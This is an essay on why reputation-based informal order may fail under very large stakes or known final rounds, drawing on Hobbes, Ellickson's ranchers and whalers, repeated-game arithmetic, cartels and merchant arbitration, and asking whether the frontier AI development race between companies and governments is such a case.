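# Large stakes and final rounds as limits of informal order, and whether the AI race is such a case

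## How repeated dealing keeps order without law

Informal order is order that people maintain through reputation, gossip, refusal to deal and retaliation, without courts or police. Neighbours who share a fence follow rules of this kind, as nineteenth-century whaling captains did. Scholars of law, economics and politics have long debated the limits of informal order, and they often expect it to fail in two situations. In the first, the stakes are so high that winning a dispute is worth a ruined reputation. In the second, the parties are about to stop dealing with each other, so they have no later retaliation to fear.

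A few companies, usually called frontier developers, are competing to build the most capable AI models, and governments take a close interest in who wins. Some observers expect one competitor to get far enough ahead that it could dominate everyone else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" for such a lead. If these observers are right, the AI race combines very large stakes with a final round. Judging how dangerous that would be requires first understanding why order without law works at all.

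### Hobbes and the need for a sovereign

The classic case against informal order is Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651). Hobbes argued that people left to themselves follow partiality, pride and revenge, and that "Covenants, without the Sword, are but Words". In the chapter on contracts, he explains that two people who swap goods on the spot don't have to trust each other, but if one performs now and the other later, whoever goes first "has no assurance the other will perform after". Hobbes thought that only fear of the consequences, or pride in not needing to break his word, might hold the second party to it. He considered such pride too rare to count on, especially among people who chase wealth or command, and thought fear of other men was strong enough only where somebody has the power to punish everyone. His remedy was a sovereign, one person or assembly to whom all the others hand over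 their power, and who can then force them to keep their agreements.

He also rejected two partial solutions, small alliances and alliances for a single war. Small alliances give no security, he wrote, because when numbers are small, a slight addition of strength to one side is enough to win, and that tempts somebody to attack. Allies who unite for a single war fall out once they have no common enemy.

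In *Leviathan*, Hobbes answers a "fool" who thinks that breaking a promise is sometimes to one's advantage. According to Corsa's *Thomas Hobbes Response to the Fool*, part of Hobbes's answer is that an unjust person's peers will eventually find him out and treat him terribly, perhaps kill him. On this reading, Hobbes comes close to admitting that reputation can do part of what a sovereign does.

### Ranchers and whalers

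The legal scholar Robert Ellickson found a good deal of order that depended little on the state. His best-known evidence, described in *Order Without Law* (1991), comes from Shasta County, a cattle-ranching area in northern California. An anonymous reader's review of the book on the blog Astral Codex Ten retells the fieldwork. California law has detailed rules on who pays when cattle stray, and the rules change depending on whether the county has declared the range "open" or "closed". The ranchers mostly misunderstand these rules and ignore them anyway. When a rancher finds a stray on his land, he reads the brand and phones the owner, who apologises and comes to fetch it. If fetching it is awkward, the finder may feed the animal for months, at a cost of perhaps $100, without asking for the money back.

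Some ranchers are careless all the same. Their neighbours then gossip about them, which is usually enough to bring an apology. If it isn't, the neighbours may drive the cow somewhere that makes it a nuisance to collect, threaten to injure it, or actually injure it. Injuring the cow is certainly illegal, but nobody gets into trouble for it. Ellickson found only two instances involving lawyers. Otherwise the ranchers keep a rough mental account and settle it in kind over years. A man who did nothing for the shared fence, for example, may make up for it by watching the house while his neighbour is away. Caplan (1992), in a review of the book, reports Ellickson's explanation that learning the law and going through formal procedures is so much trouble that most people find it easier to rely on common-sense norms.

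Ranchers can keep order fairly easily because they live next door to each other. *A Hypothesis of Wealth-Maximizing Norms* (Ellickson, 1989) shows how whalers, who did not, managed it. Whalers repeatedly had to settle who owned a whale that one ship had wounded and another had caught. In the Greenland fishery, where the whales were slow and docile, a crew owned a whale for as long as a line held it to their boat. Sperm whales were faster and often broke free, so the American crews who hunted them tended to award the whale to the owner of the first harpoon to strike it, provided he stayed in fresh pursuit. No trade association or government seems to have issued either rule. Ships often met at sea, where their officers would visit each other for hours, and captains from the same small port had to worry about gossip at home. American whalers settled these disputes without American courts for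 more than a century, until a handful of cases arose in the 1850s and 1860s, when the industry was in decline.

A later study of the British law of whaling, *Fast-Fish, Loose-Fish* (2009), supports Ellickson's view that the customs were remarkably effective, with litigation rare and violence even rarer, but finds that whalers did not follow them as universally as he believed.

### What "workaday affairs" leaves out

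From these cases Ellickson drew the general hypothesis that members of a close-knit group develop and maintain norms that maximise the welfare they get from their "workaday affairs" with one another. The hypothesis is limited to close-knit groups and to workaday affairs. A group is close-knit when many of its members hold some informal power over the rest and news of how people behave gets around easily. It need not be small. The people of a remote island are close-knit in this sense, unlike the customers of an airport bar.

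"Workaday affairs" is the more important limit here. As Astral Codex Ten explains, Ellickson takes for granted the ground rules that let people hold and trade property, including rules against murder, theft and enslavement. He does so because claiming that a norm maximises welfare requires a measure of what people value. That measure comes from their voluntary exchanges, which presuppose that nobody can simply take what he wants. The hypothesis therefore does not cover the ground rules themselves. The article on whaling has a similar restriction, to the "ordinary run of problems".

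So Hobbes and Ellickson disagree less than it first appears. Hobbes worried mainly about life and possession, and Ellickson mainly describes what people do once those are fairly safe. In Shasta County they were safe partly because the State of California could step in, however little the ranchers thought about it. The whalers are better evidence against Hobbes, since they worked out who owned what on the high seas, but they were quarrelling over carcasses, not over who would rule the ocean. The hypothesis does not imply that neighbourly norms would contain a fight for dominance over the whole group, or that they would fail to.

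Ellickson's theory has other gaps. Caplan complains that it doesn't explain how efficient norms drive out inefficient ones. The Astral Codex Ten reviewer warns that it risks circularity, because anyone who infers people's values from their norms will find that the norms serve those values. Even if both criticisms are right, these groups kept the peace without going to court.

### The arithmetic of retaliation

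A self-interested rancher may feed somebody else's cow partly out of conscience. *Norms in Law and Economics* (McAdams and Rasmusen 2005) lists guilt and the wish for esteem among the reasons people follow norms. It also describes a motive that needs no conscience, in which a person gives up a profit today because a good reputation will bring him more profit later. Game theorists study this second motive with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, meaning to break the cooperative rule for their own gain. The payoffs here are the usual textbook ones.

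| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3 for each | 0 for you, 5 for the other |
| **You defect** | 5 for you, 0 for the other | 1 for each |

Whatever the other player does, you score more by defecting. You get 5 instead of 3 if he cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if he defects. He faces the same choice, so two players who reason this way get 1 each, although both would prefer 3 each. If they meet only once, this is a simple version of Hobbes's problem.

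Now suppose the players play the game repeatedly. Let d, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a player puts on the next round relative to the present one. It is lower when the player is impatient or doubts that there will be a next round. Suppose also that each player cooperates until the other defects, and then defects forever. A player considering cheating can then compare the immediate gain with the loss in later rounds, weighted by d.

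1. By defecting now he gets 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2.
2. In every later round he gets 1 instead of 3, a loss of 2 each time.
3. The next round counts for d, the one after that for d², and so on, so the loss in today's terms is 2 × (d + d² + d³ + ...). The series in the brackets adds up to d/(1−d).
4. Cheating does not pay as long as the gain is no bigger than the loss: 2 ≤ 2d/(1−d). Dividing by 2 and rearranging gives d ≥ 0.5.

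At d = 0.9, cheating gains the player 2 now and loses 18 in the future, so cooperation can last. At d = 0.4, the future loss is only about 1.3, so the player cheats. Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee cooperation, because two players who always defect and expect each other to do so are also in equilibrium, at any value of d. A group still needs some way to arrive at cooperation.

Permanent retaliation is also the harshest punishment available in this game. Ellickson relied heavily on a milder strategy, tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. Against tit-for-tat, a cheat can take his 5, accept a 0 in the next round, and go back to cooperating. He gains 2 now and loses 3 in the next round, so cooperation holds only if 2 ≤ 3d, meaning d is at least two-thirds.

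### Where the condition breaks

Suppose every payoff in the present round is k times its normal size, and later rounds return to normal. The gain from cheating grows to 2k, but the future loss stays the same. Cooperation then holds only if 2k ≤ 2d/(1−d), so k can be at most d/(1−d). At d = 0.9, cooperation can survive a dispute up to nine times the usual size, while at d = 0.5 it can't survive any increase.

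If a player cares about the next round as much as this one, d is the chance that a next round takes place, and the limit d/(1−d) is the number of further rounds he can expect. If he expects n more ordinary dealings, a dispute can be up to n times the usual size. For a dispute a thousand times the usual size, the players would need to be 99.9% sure in every round that they will meet again.

The size of a stake matters relative to the group's normal business. Ellickson notes that nineteenth-century court opinions valued single whales at $2,350 and $3,000, when the average American family earned perhaps $600 to $800 a year. (These whales had ended up in court, so they may not be typical.) Catching whales was the whalers' normal business, so k was about 1 for them, which is presumably why their customs could handle stakes worth several years of a family's income.

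Gossip raises the limit a great deal. Suppose a rancher deals with ten neighbours every season, and all of them will turn on him for good once they hear that he has cheated one. He may as well cheat all ten at once, which gains him 2k on the big dispute and 2 on each of the other nine. He then loses 2 a season from each neighbour, which comes to 180 at d = 0.9. The big dispute can therefore be up to 81 times the usual size before cheating is worthwhile, compared with nine times when only the victim retaliates. Ellickson's close-knittedness matters so much because news has to travel, and the people who hear it need some power to act on it. Mild punishment lowers the limit. Against a single tit-for-tat player at d = 0.9, a round just 1.4 times the usual size is enough to make cheating worthwhile.

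The end of a relationship has a more drastic effect. If both players know that this round is the last, neither can retaliate later, so cheating brings no future loss. Any gain from cheating is then enough to break cooperation, whether the dispute is trivial or vast. Having ten angry neighbours makes no difference, because none of them can retaliate later either.

Doubt about the future can be enough to make a player defect. In this game, a player who thinks another round is less likely than not will defect even at normal stakes. Larger stakes require more confidence in another round. In a dispute five times the usual size, cooperation requires d to be at least five-sixths, so a player who sees a one-in-five chance that the dispute is the last will defect.

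This account leaves out conscience. People can feel guilty even if they expect no future dealings and nobody is watching, so guilt could still restrain somebody in a final round. It is less effective when the stakes are very large because, as McAdams and Rasmusen observe, more people will break a norm if the material benefit of breaking it rises while the guilt stays the same.

Few people dispute the arithmetic of repeated dealing, but they disagree about how well it describes real groups and which numbers fit the AI race. One view is that informal order handles everyday friction but fails once a dispute is large enough. A related view is that it is vulnerable when dealings are about to end. If everyone knows the number of rounds in advance, the temptation to cheat in the last round can undermine cooperation in each earlier round, back to the first (backward induction). Others dispute both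 views, claiming that people often keep cooperating when the stakes are high and the end is in sight.

The dispute over AI follows the same lines. Some hold that the race is a final round with a single winner, so k is huge and the future counts for almost nothing. Others reply that rivals will still be dealing with each other after any breakthrough, or that the race is closer to a stag hunt than a prisoner's dilemma, so each side does best by cooperating as long as the other does too. If the pessimists are right, retaliation could not bind the parties, and Hobbes's sovereign does not exist between states, so it is an open question what could.

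## The case that informal order fails when a dispute is large

Fear of retaliation can only settle disputes up to a certain size, because the gain from cheating rises with the stakes while the later punishment does not. People who think informal order fails in large disputes believe that real disputes often pass this limit. They can point to business partners who fell out when a market boomed, and to ranchers who normally settled disputes among themselves but went to court or reached for a gun when the stakes were large.

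### The self-enforcing range

In *Why Hold-Ups Occur* (1996), the economist Benjamin Klein considered firms that depend on each other under contracts too incomplete for a court to enforce in full. Either firm could exploit the gaps, but it would lose the other's business and perhaps the trust of other customers. Klein called the market conditions in which this threat deters both firms the "self-enforcing range". Outside that range, the threat fails because one firm gains more by reneging than it loses.

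Suppose a parts maker earns 10 a year from a customer and values each year's profit at 0.9 times the previous year's. Her future business is then worth 90 to him. In a normal year, he could extract a one-off payment of 30 by threatening to stop deliveries at an awkward moment, but she would then go elsewhere, so he keeps to their agreement. In an exceptional year, a stoppage would be so damaging that she would pay 120 to avoid it. He would then gain 30 overall by reneging, even after losing her future business.

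He has a reason to squeeze her only because the good year is exceptional. If her business has grown permanently, and his annual profit from it has risen from 10 to 40, her future custom is worth 360 to him and he has no reason to squeeze her for 120. Larger stakes don't weaken informal order when the value of the relationship grows with them.

Klein's best-known example is Fisher Body, which made car bodies for General Motors under a long contract signed in 1919. On his account, demand for closed cars grew far more than either firm had expected, and Fisher exploited the terms until General Motors bought it outright in 1926. Ronald Coase, whose argument about a rancher and a farmer Ellickson had gone to Shasta County to test, later studied the history and concluded that no such hold-up had happened. The idea of a self-enforcing range doesn't depend on the Fisher story, but an example that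 historians agreed on would make it more convincing.

### Who went to court in Shasta County

In *Of Coase and Cattle* (1986), an article that preceded his book, Ellickson found that in most years nobody in Shasta County filed a lawsuit over trespassing cattle. In one sentence about the size of stakes, he wrote that people with unusual losses were more likely to ask for money, which he called a "potentially deviant step".

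This sentence rests on thin evidence from two insurance adjusters, whose companies seem to have received fewer than ten trespass claims from the county in a typical year. The usual claimant was a homeowner whose shrubs had been trampled by a neighbour's escaped horse. The horse usually belonged to a ranchette owner, someone with a small country plot and perhaps a few animals. Most people would not consider trampled shrubs a large stake. The adjuster whose company insured most of the ranchers could not remember any claim by a rancher in twenty years.

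The two disputes that reached a lawyer were small as well. Around 1978, Tom Hailey (the names are Ellickson's pseudonyms) found Curtis McCall's cattle on his land. McCall acted as though they had strayed, but Hailey then found a salt block, which suggested that McCall had put them there on purpose. Hailey consulted a lawyer, and McCall eventually paid him a small sum.

In the other dispute, Frank Ellis's cattle kept breaking into Doug Heinz's field. Heinz seized three of them and fed them for three months without telling Ellis. He returned them when Ellis indicated he would pay for their keep, but Ellis then refused. In January 1981 Heinz sued for $750. Ellis countersued for $1,500 in compensation and $10,000 in punitive damages, claiming Heinz had shot two of his cows, which Heinz denied. They settled that December, with Ellis's insurer paying Heinz $300 plus $100 towards his lawyer.

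Ellis's wider conduct is better evidence that size matters. By 1981 he was letting two or three thousand cattle roam in an area where nearly every other rancher kept his behind fences, and his men used other people's unfenced land as free pasture. The neighbours gossiped about him and reported him to the county Cattlemen's Association, expecting a big rancher to value the opinion of other big ranchers, but he didn't care about either. At least eight of them gave up and built fences at their own expense. Ellis finally put up three miles of roadside fence, which may have cost him $10,000, after an elected county supervisor threatened to support "closing" the range, which would have made Ellis liable for any damage his cattle did.

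Ellickson attributes Ellis's behaviour to his personality and his shallow roots in the county. But free grass for thousands of cattle was presumably worth much more to Ellis than a good name among people with twenty acres each. By that reckoning, gossip could not harm him enough to change his behaviour, and he responded only to a threat to change the law.

Collisions between cars and cattle brought in the law more often. Astral Codex Ten mentions a couple with too little liability insurance who lost $100,000 after a motorist hit three cattle. In a review of *Order Without Law*, Herbert Jacob says Ellickson attributes the use of law in these cases to the involvement of insurance companies and strangers, and only occasionally to large stakes. Jacob also notes that people mostly settled minor collisions informally.

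### Shot cattle and the Johnson County War

The people of Shasta County were more willing to use violence than to sue. Six landowners, whom Ellickson described as "not noticeably less civilized than the others", told him they had threatened to kill a neighbour's trespassing animals, and he learned the names of two people who had shot some. One rancher warned a law enforcement official that he planned to castrate a troublesome bull. The official replied that he "would have deaf ears", and the rancher said he went ahead. Some of Ellis's neighbours reportedly stole his cattle. Ellickson had no doubt that fear of physical retaliation was one of the main reasons for order in the county.

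In Wyoming a century earlier, violence over cattle turned into a small war. Large cattle companies began with ordinary informal sanctions, blacklisting cowboys who kept their own cattle and shutting suspected rustlers out of the yearly round-up. The excluded men responded by planning their own round-up. Ellickson mentions in a footnote that the companies raised an army to invade Johnson County because small ranchers there, whom the companies accused of rustling, were using force against company animals.

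In April 1892 about fifty men, roughly half of them gunmen hired in Texas, rode into the county with a list of people to kill. They killed two men at a ranch cabin on 9 April. Two hundred or more armed residents then surrounded the invaders at another ranch and might well have killed them all if President Benjamin Harrison had not sent in the cavalry. The soldiers took the invaders into custody, but no court convicted any of them.

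The Johnson County conflict fits the stakes view very well, though it is less clear that *informal* order was what failed. The companies had lost a great many cattle in the winter of 1886–87, and control of the range must have looked worth more to them than anything the small ranchers could later withhold. But the county had a sheriff and courts, and the companies complained that local juries would not convict rustlers. They turned to guns after both a boycott and the law had failed to get them what they wanted.

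The California gold rush is a better example of order without a state, since miners began staking claims before there was much government. They drew up their own codes, which many writers have taken as proof that people can create property rights by themselves. Karen Clay and Gavin Wright disagreed in *Order Without Law?* (2005). They found that the codes gave about as much attention to the rights of men who wanted to take over claims as to the rights of men who held them, and that miners lived with constant insecurity and quarrelling. On their account, miners were racing to find a few very rich deposits. The codes kept some order as claims changed hands, but miners had much less security than Shasta County ranchers.

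### Strangers

In nearly all of these cases the parties were also strangers, or close to it. Hailey spent much of his time outside the county, and people thought him a recluse. McCall had arrived in the late 1970s, and the Haileys called him a "Texan" as an insult. Heinz had come from southern California in 1978. Ellickson concludes that none of the four men knew how neighbours were supposed to behave. Many Wyoming cattle companies had investors in the East or in Britain, and the gold miners came from all over the world. Perhaps these disputes turned nasty because of who was involved, and the size of the stakes mattered little.

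A good deal of evidence supports this. Ellickson quotes the legal scholar Marc Galanter, who observed that American lawsuits tend to be between people who never had a continuing relationship or whose relationship has already ruptured. He also cites historical work on Plymouth, Massachusetts, and a study of a Bavarian village, both of which found that people on the margins of the community did more than their share of the litigating. Trautner's *Insiders, Outsiders, Injuries, and Law* describes David Engel's study of a place he called Sander County, where longtime residents, unlike outsiders, typically settled their many disputes informally.

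Lawsuits are a poor measure of whether informal order has failed. The anthropologist Barbara Yngvesson, in *Beastly Neighbors* (1993), suggests that people in Shasta County may have put up with small losses partly because they had little choice. Many courts regard quarrels between neighbours as a nuisance, lawyers don't want such cases, and a filing fee can be more than the claim is worth. If she is right, people would sue more often over larger sums even while staying just as attached to neighbourly norms, because a large claim covers the cost of suing. The same incentive could produce the rule that serious collisions go to law and minor ones don't.

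Violence, too, can be a sign that informal order is working. The sociologist Donald Black argued that much of what we call crime is retaliation by people trying to punish somebody for a wrong. *Norms and Law* (Richman 2012) likewise counts violence, along with shunning and social disdain, among the sanctions that take the place of the state's. In Shasta County, killing a neighbor's cow was often part of how the system worked. Ellickson ranks the residents' countermeasures by seriousness, and he puts hurting an animal under the mildest heading, self-help, and lawsuits at the most serious end. The proper amount of self-help was "just enough to 'get even'", and people felt most justified in shooting a cow if they had warned its owner first.

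Black's argument is weaker for Johnson County. The invaders also thought they were punishing thieves, so on his account the raid was social control too, but it still brought the two sides close to a massacre. Order depends on whether the people punished accept the punishment or hit back harder. In Shasta County, the victims of retaliation mostly seem to have started fixing their fences.

The explanation from social distance has its own weakness, because it can be hard to say who is an outsider before the trouble starts. Ellis had lived in the county for nearly a decade when the president of the Cattlemen's Association explained that gossip wouldn't work on him because he hadn't been there "all that long". Jacob complains that Ellickson never says where a tight-knit group stops being tight-knit. Yngvesson thinks that calling people "odd ducks" was one way established cattlemen defended their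 position, and that the odd ducks were fighting over who got to define neighbourliness. If residents decide that a man is an outsider because he sued, his being an outsider can't explain the lawsuit.

### Cases that separate size from distance

A few comparisons come close to holding one of the two factors constant. Ellis's cattle also ate six or seven tons of Larry Brennan's hay, worth $300 to $500, which is in the same range as Heinz's claim. Heinz sued, but Brennan refused even the hay Ellis offered in return, partly because he thought he should have fenced the bales and partly because he preferred to have Ellis in his debt, which he expected would give him some leverage later. The size of the loss can't explain the difference, but Brennan's expectation of further dealings might, and so might temperament, since Heinz was short-tempered.

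Social distance alone was enough to send some small disputes to court. Bob Moquet and his brother, old-school ranchers, repeatedly brought small claims against motorists who had killed their cattle. According to Yngvesson, Ellickson thought this not entirely improper because the defendants were truckers, "strangers from another subculture".

The evidence on theft is mixed. Shasta County's long-established ranchers prided themselves on never calling in officials, but they made an exception when rustlers took their animals. The larger stakes seem to explain the exception, since a stolen cow is a far bigger loss than some eaten grass. But Ellickson also cites a study of shepherds in Sardinia who dealt with rustling themselves, without going to court, though the stakes there were presumably no smaller.

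A very large dispute inside a very close-knit group would be a real test of the stakes view. The Maine lobster fishery offers something like this. *The Lobster Gangs of Maine* (James Acheson, 1988) describes how the fishermen of each harbour defend a territory that state law does not recognise. A man who sets traps in the wrong place usually gets a warning first, such as a knot tied around his buoy. If he ignores it, somebody cuts his traps loose, which is illegal. Fishermen generally keep quiet about who did it and try not to escalate, because everybody has hundreds of traps in the water and nobody can guard them.

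On Matinicus, an island some twenty miles out to sea with a few dozen residents, this restraint broke down in July 2009, when one lobsterman shot another in the neck during a quarrel over traps. The victim survived, and a jury later acquitted the shooter. The people involved had known each other for years in a very close-knit place, so social distance does little to explain the shooting. The quarrel grew out of a dispute over whether the shooter's son-in-law, originally from the mainland, had any right to fish there. That right matters much more than a few lost traps because it determines a family's income for decades, and the dispute was also about who belonged. The shooting shows that close ties can fail in a large dispute, but it is one case in a fishery that has had countless quarrels over territory, so it is little evidence of how often they fail.

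### The same rivals in good years and bad

Cartels allow a cleaner comparison, since the same firms face each other year after year while the stakes rise and fall. They have to rely on informal order because no American court will enforce an agreement to fix prices. In the basic model of cartels in Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner's *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms* (1986), demand varies at random from one period to the next, and firms see how strong it is before setting prices.

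Suppose two firms sell the same product. In an ordinary year, they can earn a profit of 5 each by keeping the price high. If one firm undercuts the other slightly, it takes all the customers and earns 10, a gain of 5. The other firm then cuts its price to cost forever, and neither makes a profit again. If each firm values profit next year at 0.6 times the same profit this year, the firm that undercut loses 5 × 0.6/0.4 = 7.5 in future profit, so undercutting doesn't pay.

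Now suppose a rare boom lets the firms make 30 between them. A firm that undercut the other would gain 15, twice what it would lose from the punishment. The firms can't hold the full cartel price, but they can cooperate at a lower price that brings their joint profit down to 15. Each then makes 7.5, and a firm that cheated would gain 7.5, no more than it would lose. The cartel survives, but with half the profit it could have made in the boom.

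Rotemberg and Saloner pointed to the price of cement, which tended to fall relative to other prices when the economy was strong, and to the price war between American car makers in 1955, a record year for sales. They also thought their model fitted the railroad cartel that set freight rates out of Chicago in the 1880s. Glenn Ellison re-examined the railroad evidence in 1994 and found little support for their explanation. He found more support for a rival theory by Edward Green and Robert Porter, in which price wars follow *weak* demand, because a firm that suddenly loses customers can't tell a slump from a competitor's secret discounts.

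Severin Borenstein and Andrea Shepard found better support for the underlying logic in a 1996 study of American petrol stations. For the same level of current demand, stations' margins were higher when demand was likely to rise the following month and lower when it was likely to fall, as one would expect if firms weigh today's gain from cheating against tomorrow's loss. The effect was modest, and it involved seasonal swings in demand, which are tiny compared with a prize that could end the competition altogether.

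## The case that reputation fails when dealings are about to end

A petrol station owner who undercuts his neighbours in a good month has to face them again the next month. If he has already agreed to sell the station, he can cheat them over even a small sum without meeting them again. Cooperation may break down long before the end, as soon as everyone can foresee it.

### Reasoning back from the last round

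Suppose two traders play the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as before, so each gets 3 in a round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. Both know they will play exactly ten rounds.

1. Round ten has no later punishment, so both defect and get 1.
2. In round nine, each knows that the other will defect in round ten anyway. Good behaviour now can't buy cooperation later and bad behaviour can't lose it, so both defect.
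3. In round eight, they reason the same way about rounds nine and ten, and both defect again.
4. The argument repeats all the way back to round one. Each trader finishes with 10, when they could have had 30 each.

If two traders know they will deal exactly ten times, backward induction implies that they won't cooperate in any round, however patient they are. Traders who always have a 90% chance of meeting again also expect ten rounds on average, but they can cooperate throughout because they don't know which round will be the last.

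The economist Lester Telser based *A Theory of Self-enforcing Agreements* (1980) on the claim that an agreement no outsider enforces can last only if there is always some chance of another round. Hiding the exact date of the last round isn't enough if everybody knows the latest possible date, because they can reason backward from there.

Threats unravel in the same way, as the economist Reinhard Selten showed in *The Chain Store Paradox* (1978). His imaginary chain has a shop in each of twenty towns. In one town after another, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If he stays out, the chain earns 5 and he earns 1. If he opens, the chain can share the market, which gives them 2 each, or start a price war, which leaves both with nothing. The chain would like to fight the first few rivals to frighten off the rest. But in the twentieth town there is nobody left to frighten,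 so it will share. Fighting in the nineteenth town would not deter the twentieth rival, so the chain will share there too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town. All twenty rivals open shops, and the chain earns 40.

Shasta County ranchers relied on threats of this kind. A rancher who drives a stray cow somewhere inconvenient for its owner does so only to discourage future strays, so he has no reason to do it if there won't be any.

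Selten called his result a paradox because he didn't think a sensible manager would act on it. He thought the chain should threaten to fight in the first seventeen towns and give in only in the last three. If the rivals believe the threat, the chain earns 17 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 91. Selten said he would play it that way himself, and laboratory players, who often cooperate until shortly before a known end, seem to act more as he would than as his proof predicts. The proof holds only if each player knows the end date, is sure that the others are selfish and logical, and is sure that the others are sure of it too. Field evidence is needed to show how much cheating a visible end causes among people who lack this certainty.

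### Whalers in court

The few lawsuits that American whalers brought may be evidence that reputation fails when dealings are about to end. Ellickson counted five reported American cases over whales at sea, all from the Sea of Okhotsk, between Siberia and Japan. In four of them, the whale was caught between 1852 and 1862. The fifth decision, from 1872, does not give the year of the catch.

In a footnote, Ellickson suggests that the whalers who ended up in court may have seen themselves "nearing their last periods of play" and decided to defect. The American fleet peaked at over 700 ships in about 1846, began to shrink in the 1850s and suffered badly in the Civil War. In two of the cases both ships came from New Bedford, where gossip should have been as strong as anywhere. Elsewhere in the article, he calls the idea only a "scrap of evidence".

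Some details support him. In two of the cases, the defendants look more like opportunists than men who had misunderstood a rule. They had cut up a whale that another crew had killed, anchored and marked with a flag the day before, which would be hard to mistake for an unclaimed one. Even the Dutch whaling law of 1695, which let anybody take a carcass that its crew had left on the ice, protected one that was moored near the shore and marked.

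The timing fits this explanation less well. The earliest of these whales was caught only about six years after the fleet's peak, and American whaling continued, though it was shrinking, into the twentieth century. A captain in 1852 could reasonably expect many more seasons. If decline had caused the lawsuits, we would also expect more of them as the fleet shrank, and some from other oceans.

Ellickson's rival explanation accounts for why the disputes arose in the Sea of Okhotsk. Most whales there were bowheads, which are fairly passive. The old Greenland rule, which required the whale to be attached to the boat by a line, may have suited them better than the first-harpoon rule. Crews used to hunting sperm whales may have had trouble switching back, so two captains could each have honestly believed that a whale was theirs. But in the 1872 case both sides agreed that New Bedford and Nantucket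 whalers had always followed the first-harpoon rule, which makes honest confusion unlikely, although Ellickson doubts that the custom was as universal as they claimed.

The historian Robert Deal goes further in *Fast-Fish, Loose-Fish*, arguing that judges made whaling customs look much more settled than they were. One of his examples comes from the logbook of William Scoresby, a young British captain. In July 1812 Scoresby sent his boats to help another ship catch a whale. The other ship's harpoon came loose, and Scoresby's men then caught the whale. Under the Greenland rule it was theirs, as his crew insisted. Scoresby agreed about the rule but thought that "the laws of honour" gave the whale to the other ship, whose captain was his father. He offered to split it. His father seemed to accept, then lost his temper and threatened to sue, but the dispute never reached a court.

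Deal concludes that the Greenland rule was "never uniformly applied at sea". Captains often ignored it and made whatever bargain seemed fair. They had good reason to, since a rival who lost a whale to them one week might have to rescue them from the ice the next. If he is right, a lawsuit may be the result of a failed bargain rather than a defection from a settled rule.

Deal's research also weakens the bowhead explanation. According to the abstract of *Fast-Fish, Loose-Fish*, American whalers had already used the first-harpoon rule on bowheads and right whales in the North Atlantic, and depositions from the earliest of the five cases show that it still prevailed in the Sea of Okhotsk. Deal instead blames environmental conditions peculiar to that sea, which he thinks overwhelmed the whalers' ability to settle their own quarrels. That would explain why the lawsuits all came from one place,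 which an industry-wide decline does not. The whaling cases are therefore weak evidence for the end-game view, though it remains a reasonable guess about the men who took flagged whales.

### Famine among the Ik

Ellickson also considered the Ik, a small people in the mountains of north-eastern Uganda. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull lived among them during a famine in the mid-1960s. In *The Mountain People* (1972), he described adults who took food from the mouths of the old and turned their children out to fend for themselves at about the age of three. On Ellickson's reading, cooperation was no longer worthwhile for the Ik because starving people who might not live until the next harvest had little to gain from their neighbours' goodwill.

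Even if Turnbull was right about what he saw, famine also turns a handful of grain into a matter of life and death, so nobody can tell from this case whether short horizons or huge stakes caused the behavior he described. The anthropologist Fredrik Barth attacked Turnbull's book in 1974, and the linguist Bernd Heine, who worked with the Ik later, reported that Turnbull had misunderstood much of their language and society. *Generosity among the Ik of Uganda* (2020), by Cathryn Townsend and colleagues, reported that Ik volunteers were about as generous as people elsewhere in games where they could give money away. This is good evidence against a uniquely selfish Ik culture, but weaker evidence of what the Ik, or anybody else, would do while starving.

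### Merchants who plan for the end

Grain traders offer better evidence, because they plan for goodwill to run out. The National Grain and Feed Association, an American trade body, has arbitrated its members' disputes since 1896. In *Merchant law in a merchant court* (1996), the legal scholar Lisa Bernstein used this system to distinguish the "relationship-preserving" norms that merchants follow while they expect to keep trading from the "end-game" norms they want applied once they no longer do.

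Suppose a mill has for years accepted one supplier's grain three days late without complaint. The mill is patient because it expects favours in return. If the two fall out, it no longer expects them and wants to enforce the contract's delivery date. The Uniform Commercial Code, which governs most sales of goods in America, tells courts to consider how the parties have behaved, so a judge might decide that three days late had become acceptable. Bernstein objects that a mill that foresees this will be less patient from the start. The association's arbitrators know the trade's customs better than any judge, yet they don't let custom or past conduct override a written contract.

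Juurikkala (2009), in *Law and Social Norms in Contractual Relationships*, summarises Bernstein's explanations of why merchants don't write their informal understandings into contracts. Haggling over remote possibilities can look like distrust or a taste for litigation. Partners can also often see things they couldn't prove to an outsider, such as whether the other side is making an honest effort. Software companies, for instance, commonly disclaim every legal warranty but promise informally to fix defects, because they fear ruinous lawsuits from unreasonable customers.

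The sociologist of law Stewart Macaulay had found a similar attitude among Wisconsin businessmen in 1963. One purchasing agent told him that you don't read contract clauses at each other "if you ever want to do business again". His remark implies that people who don't want to do business again may well cite those clauses.

All this shows that experienced traders expect informal norms to weaken at the end of a relationship, but not how often they cheat then. The arbitrators may also be strict because applying a written contract is quick and predictable, and the association wants its cases finished within six months.

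Also, a trader who is finished with one partner may still want to trade with other partners. If a member ignores an arbitration award, the association may report his conduct in its newsletter or end his membership, and either will hurt him if he wants to keep selling grain to others. The economists Paul Milgrom, Douglass North and Barry Weingast built a model of medieval merchants on the same idea. As the International Center for Law & Economics explains, a merchant who will never see his partner again is tempted to cheat him, but reputation can still restrain him if his future partners can learn what he did. Two people's last deal is a final round in the strict sense only if nobody else will be around to punish the cheat, or if the cheat no longer cares.

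### Managers about to lose their jobs

A manager who expects to be dismissed may care little about being caught misleading investors. Normally he has good reason not to mislead them, because he could lose his job and his reputation. Suppose his job is worth 90 more to him than the next best one he could get. Lying about profits would bring him a bonus of 30, with a 50% chance of exposure and dismissal. The lie would cost him 45 on average, more than the bonus, so he tells the truth. Now suppose he sees an 80% chance that the board will dismiss him this year whatever he says. The job's extra value to him falls to 18 on average, and the lie would cost him only 9, so he lies to get the bonus.

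The legal scholars Jennifer Arlen and William Carney tested this idea in *Vicarious Liability for Fraud on Securities Markets* (1992). They examined American cases of "fraud on the market", in which somebody misleads investors at large and so distorts the share price. They concluded that managers usually commit such fraud when they fear they are in their last period of employment. This supported their main argument that making the company pay is a poor way to deter fraud. A company can pass the punishment on by dismissing the manager, but dismissal is no threat to a manager who already expects it.

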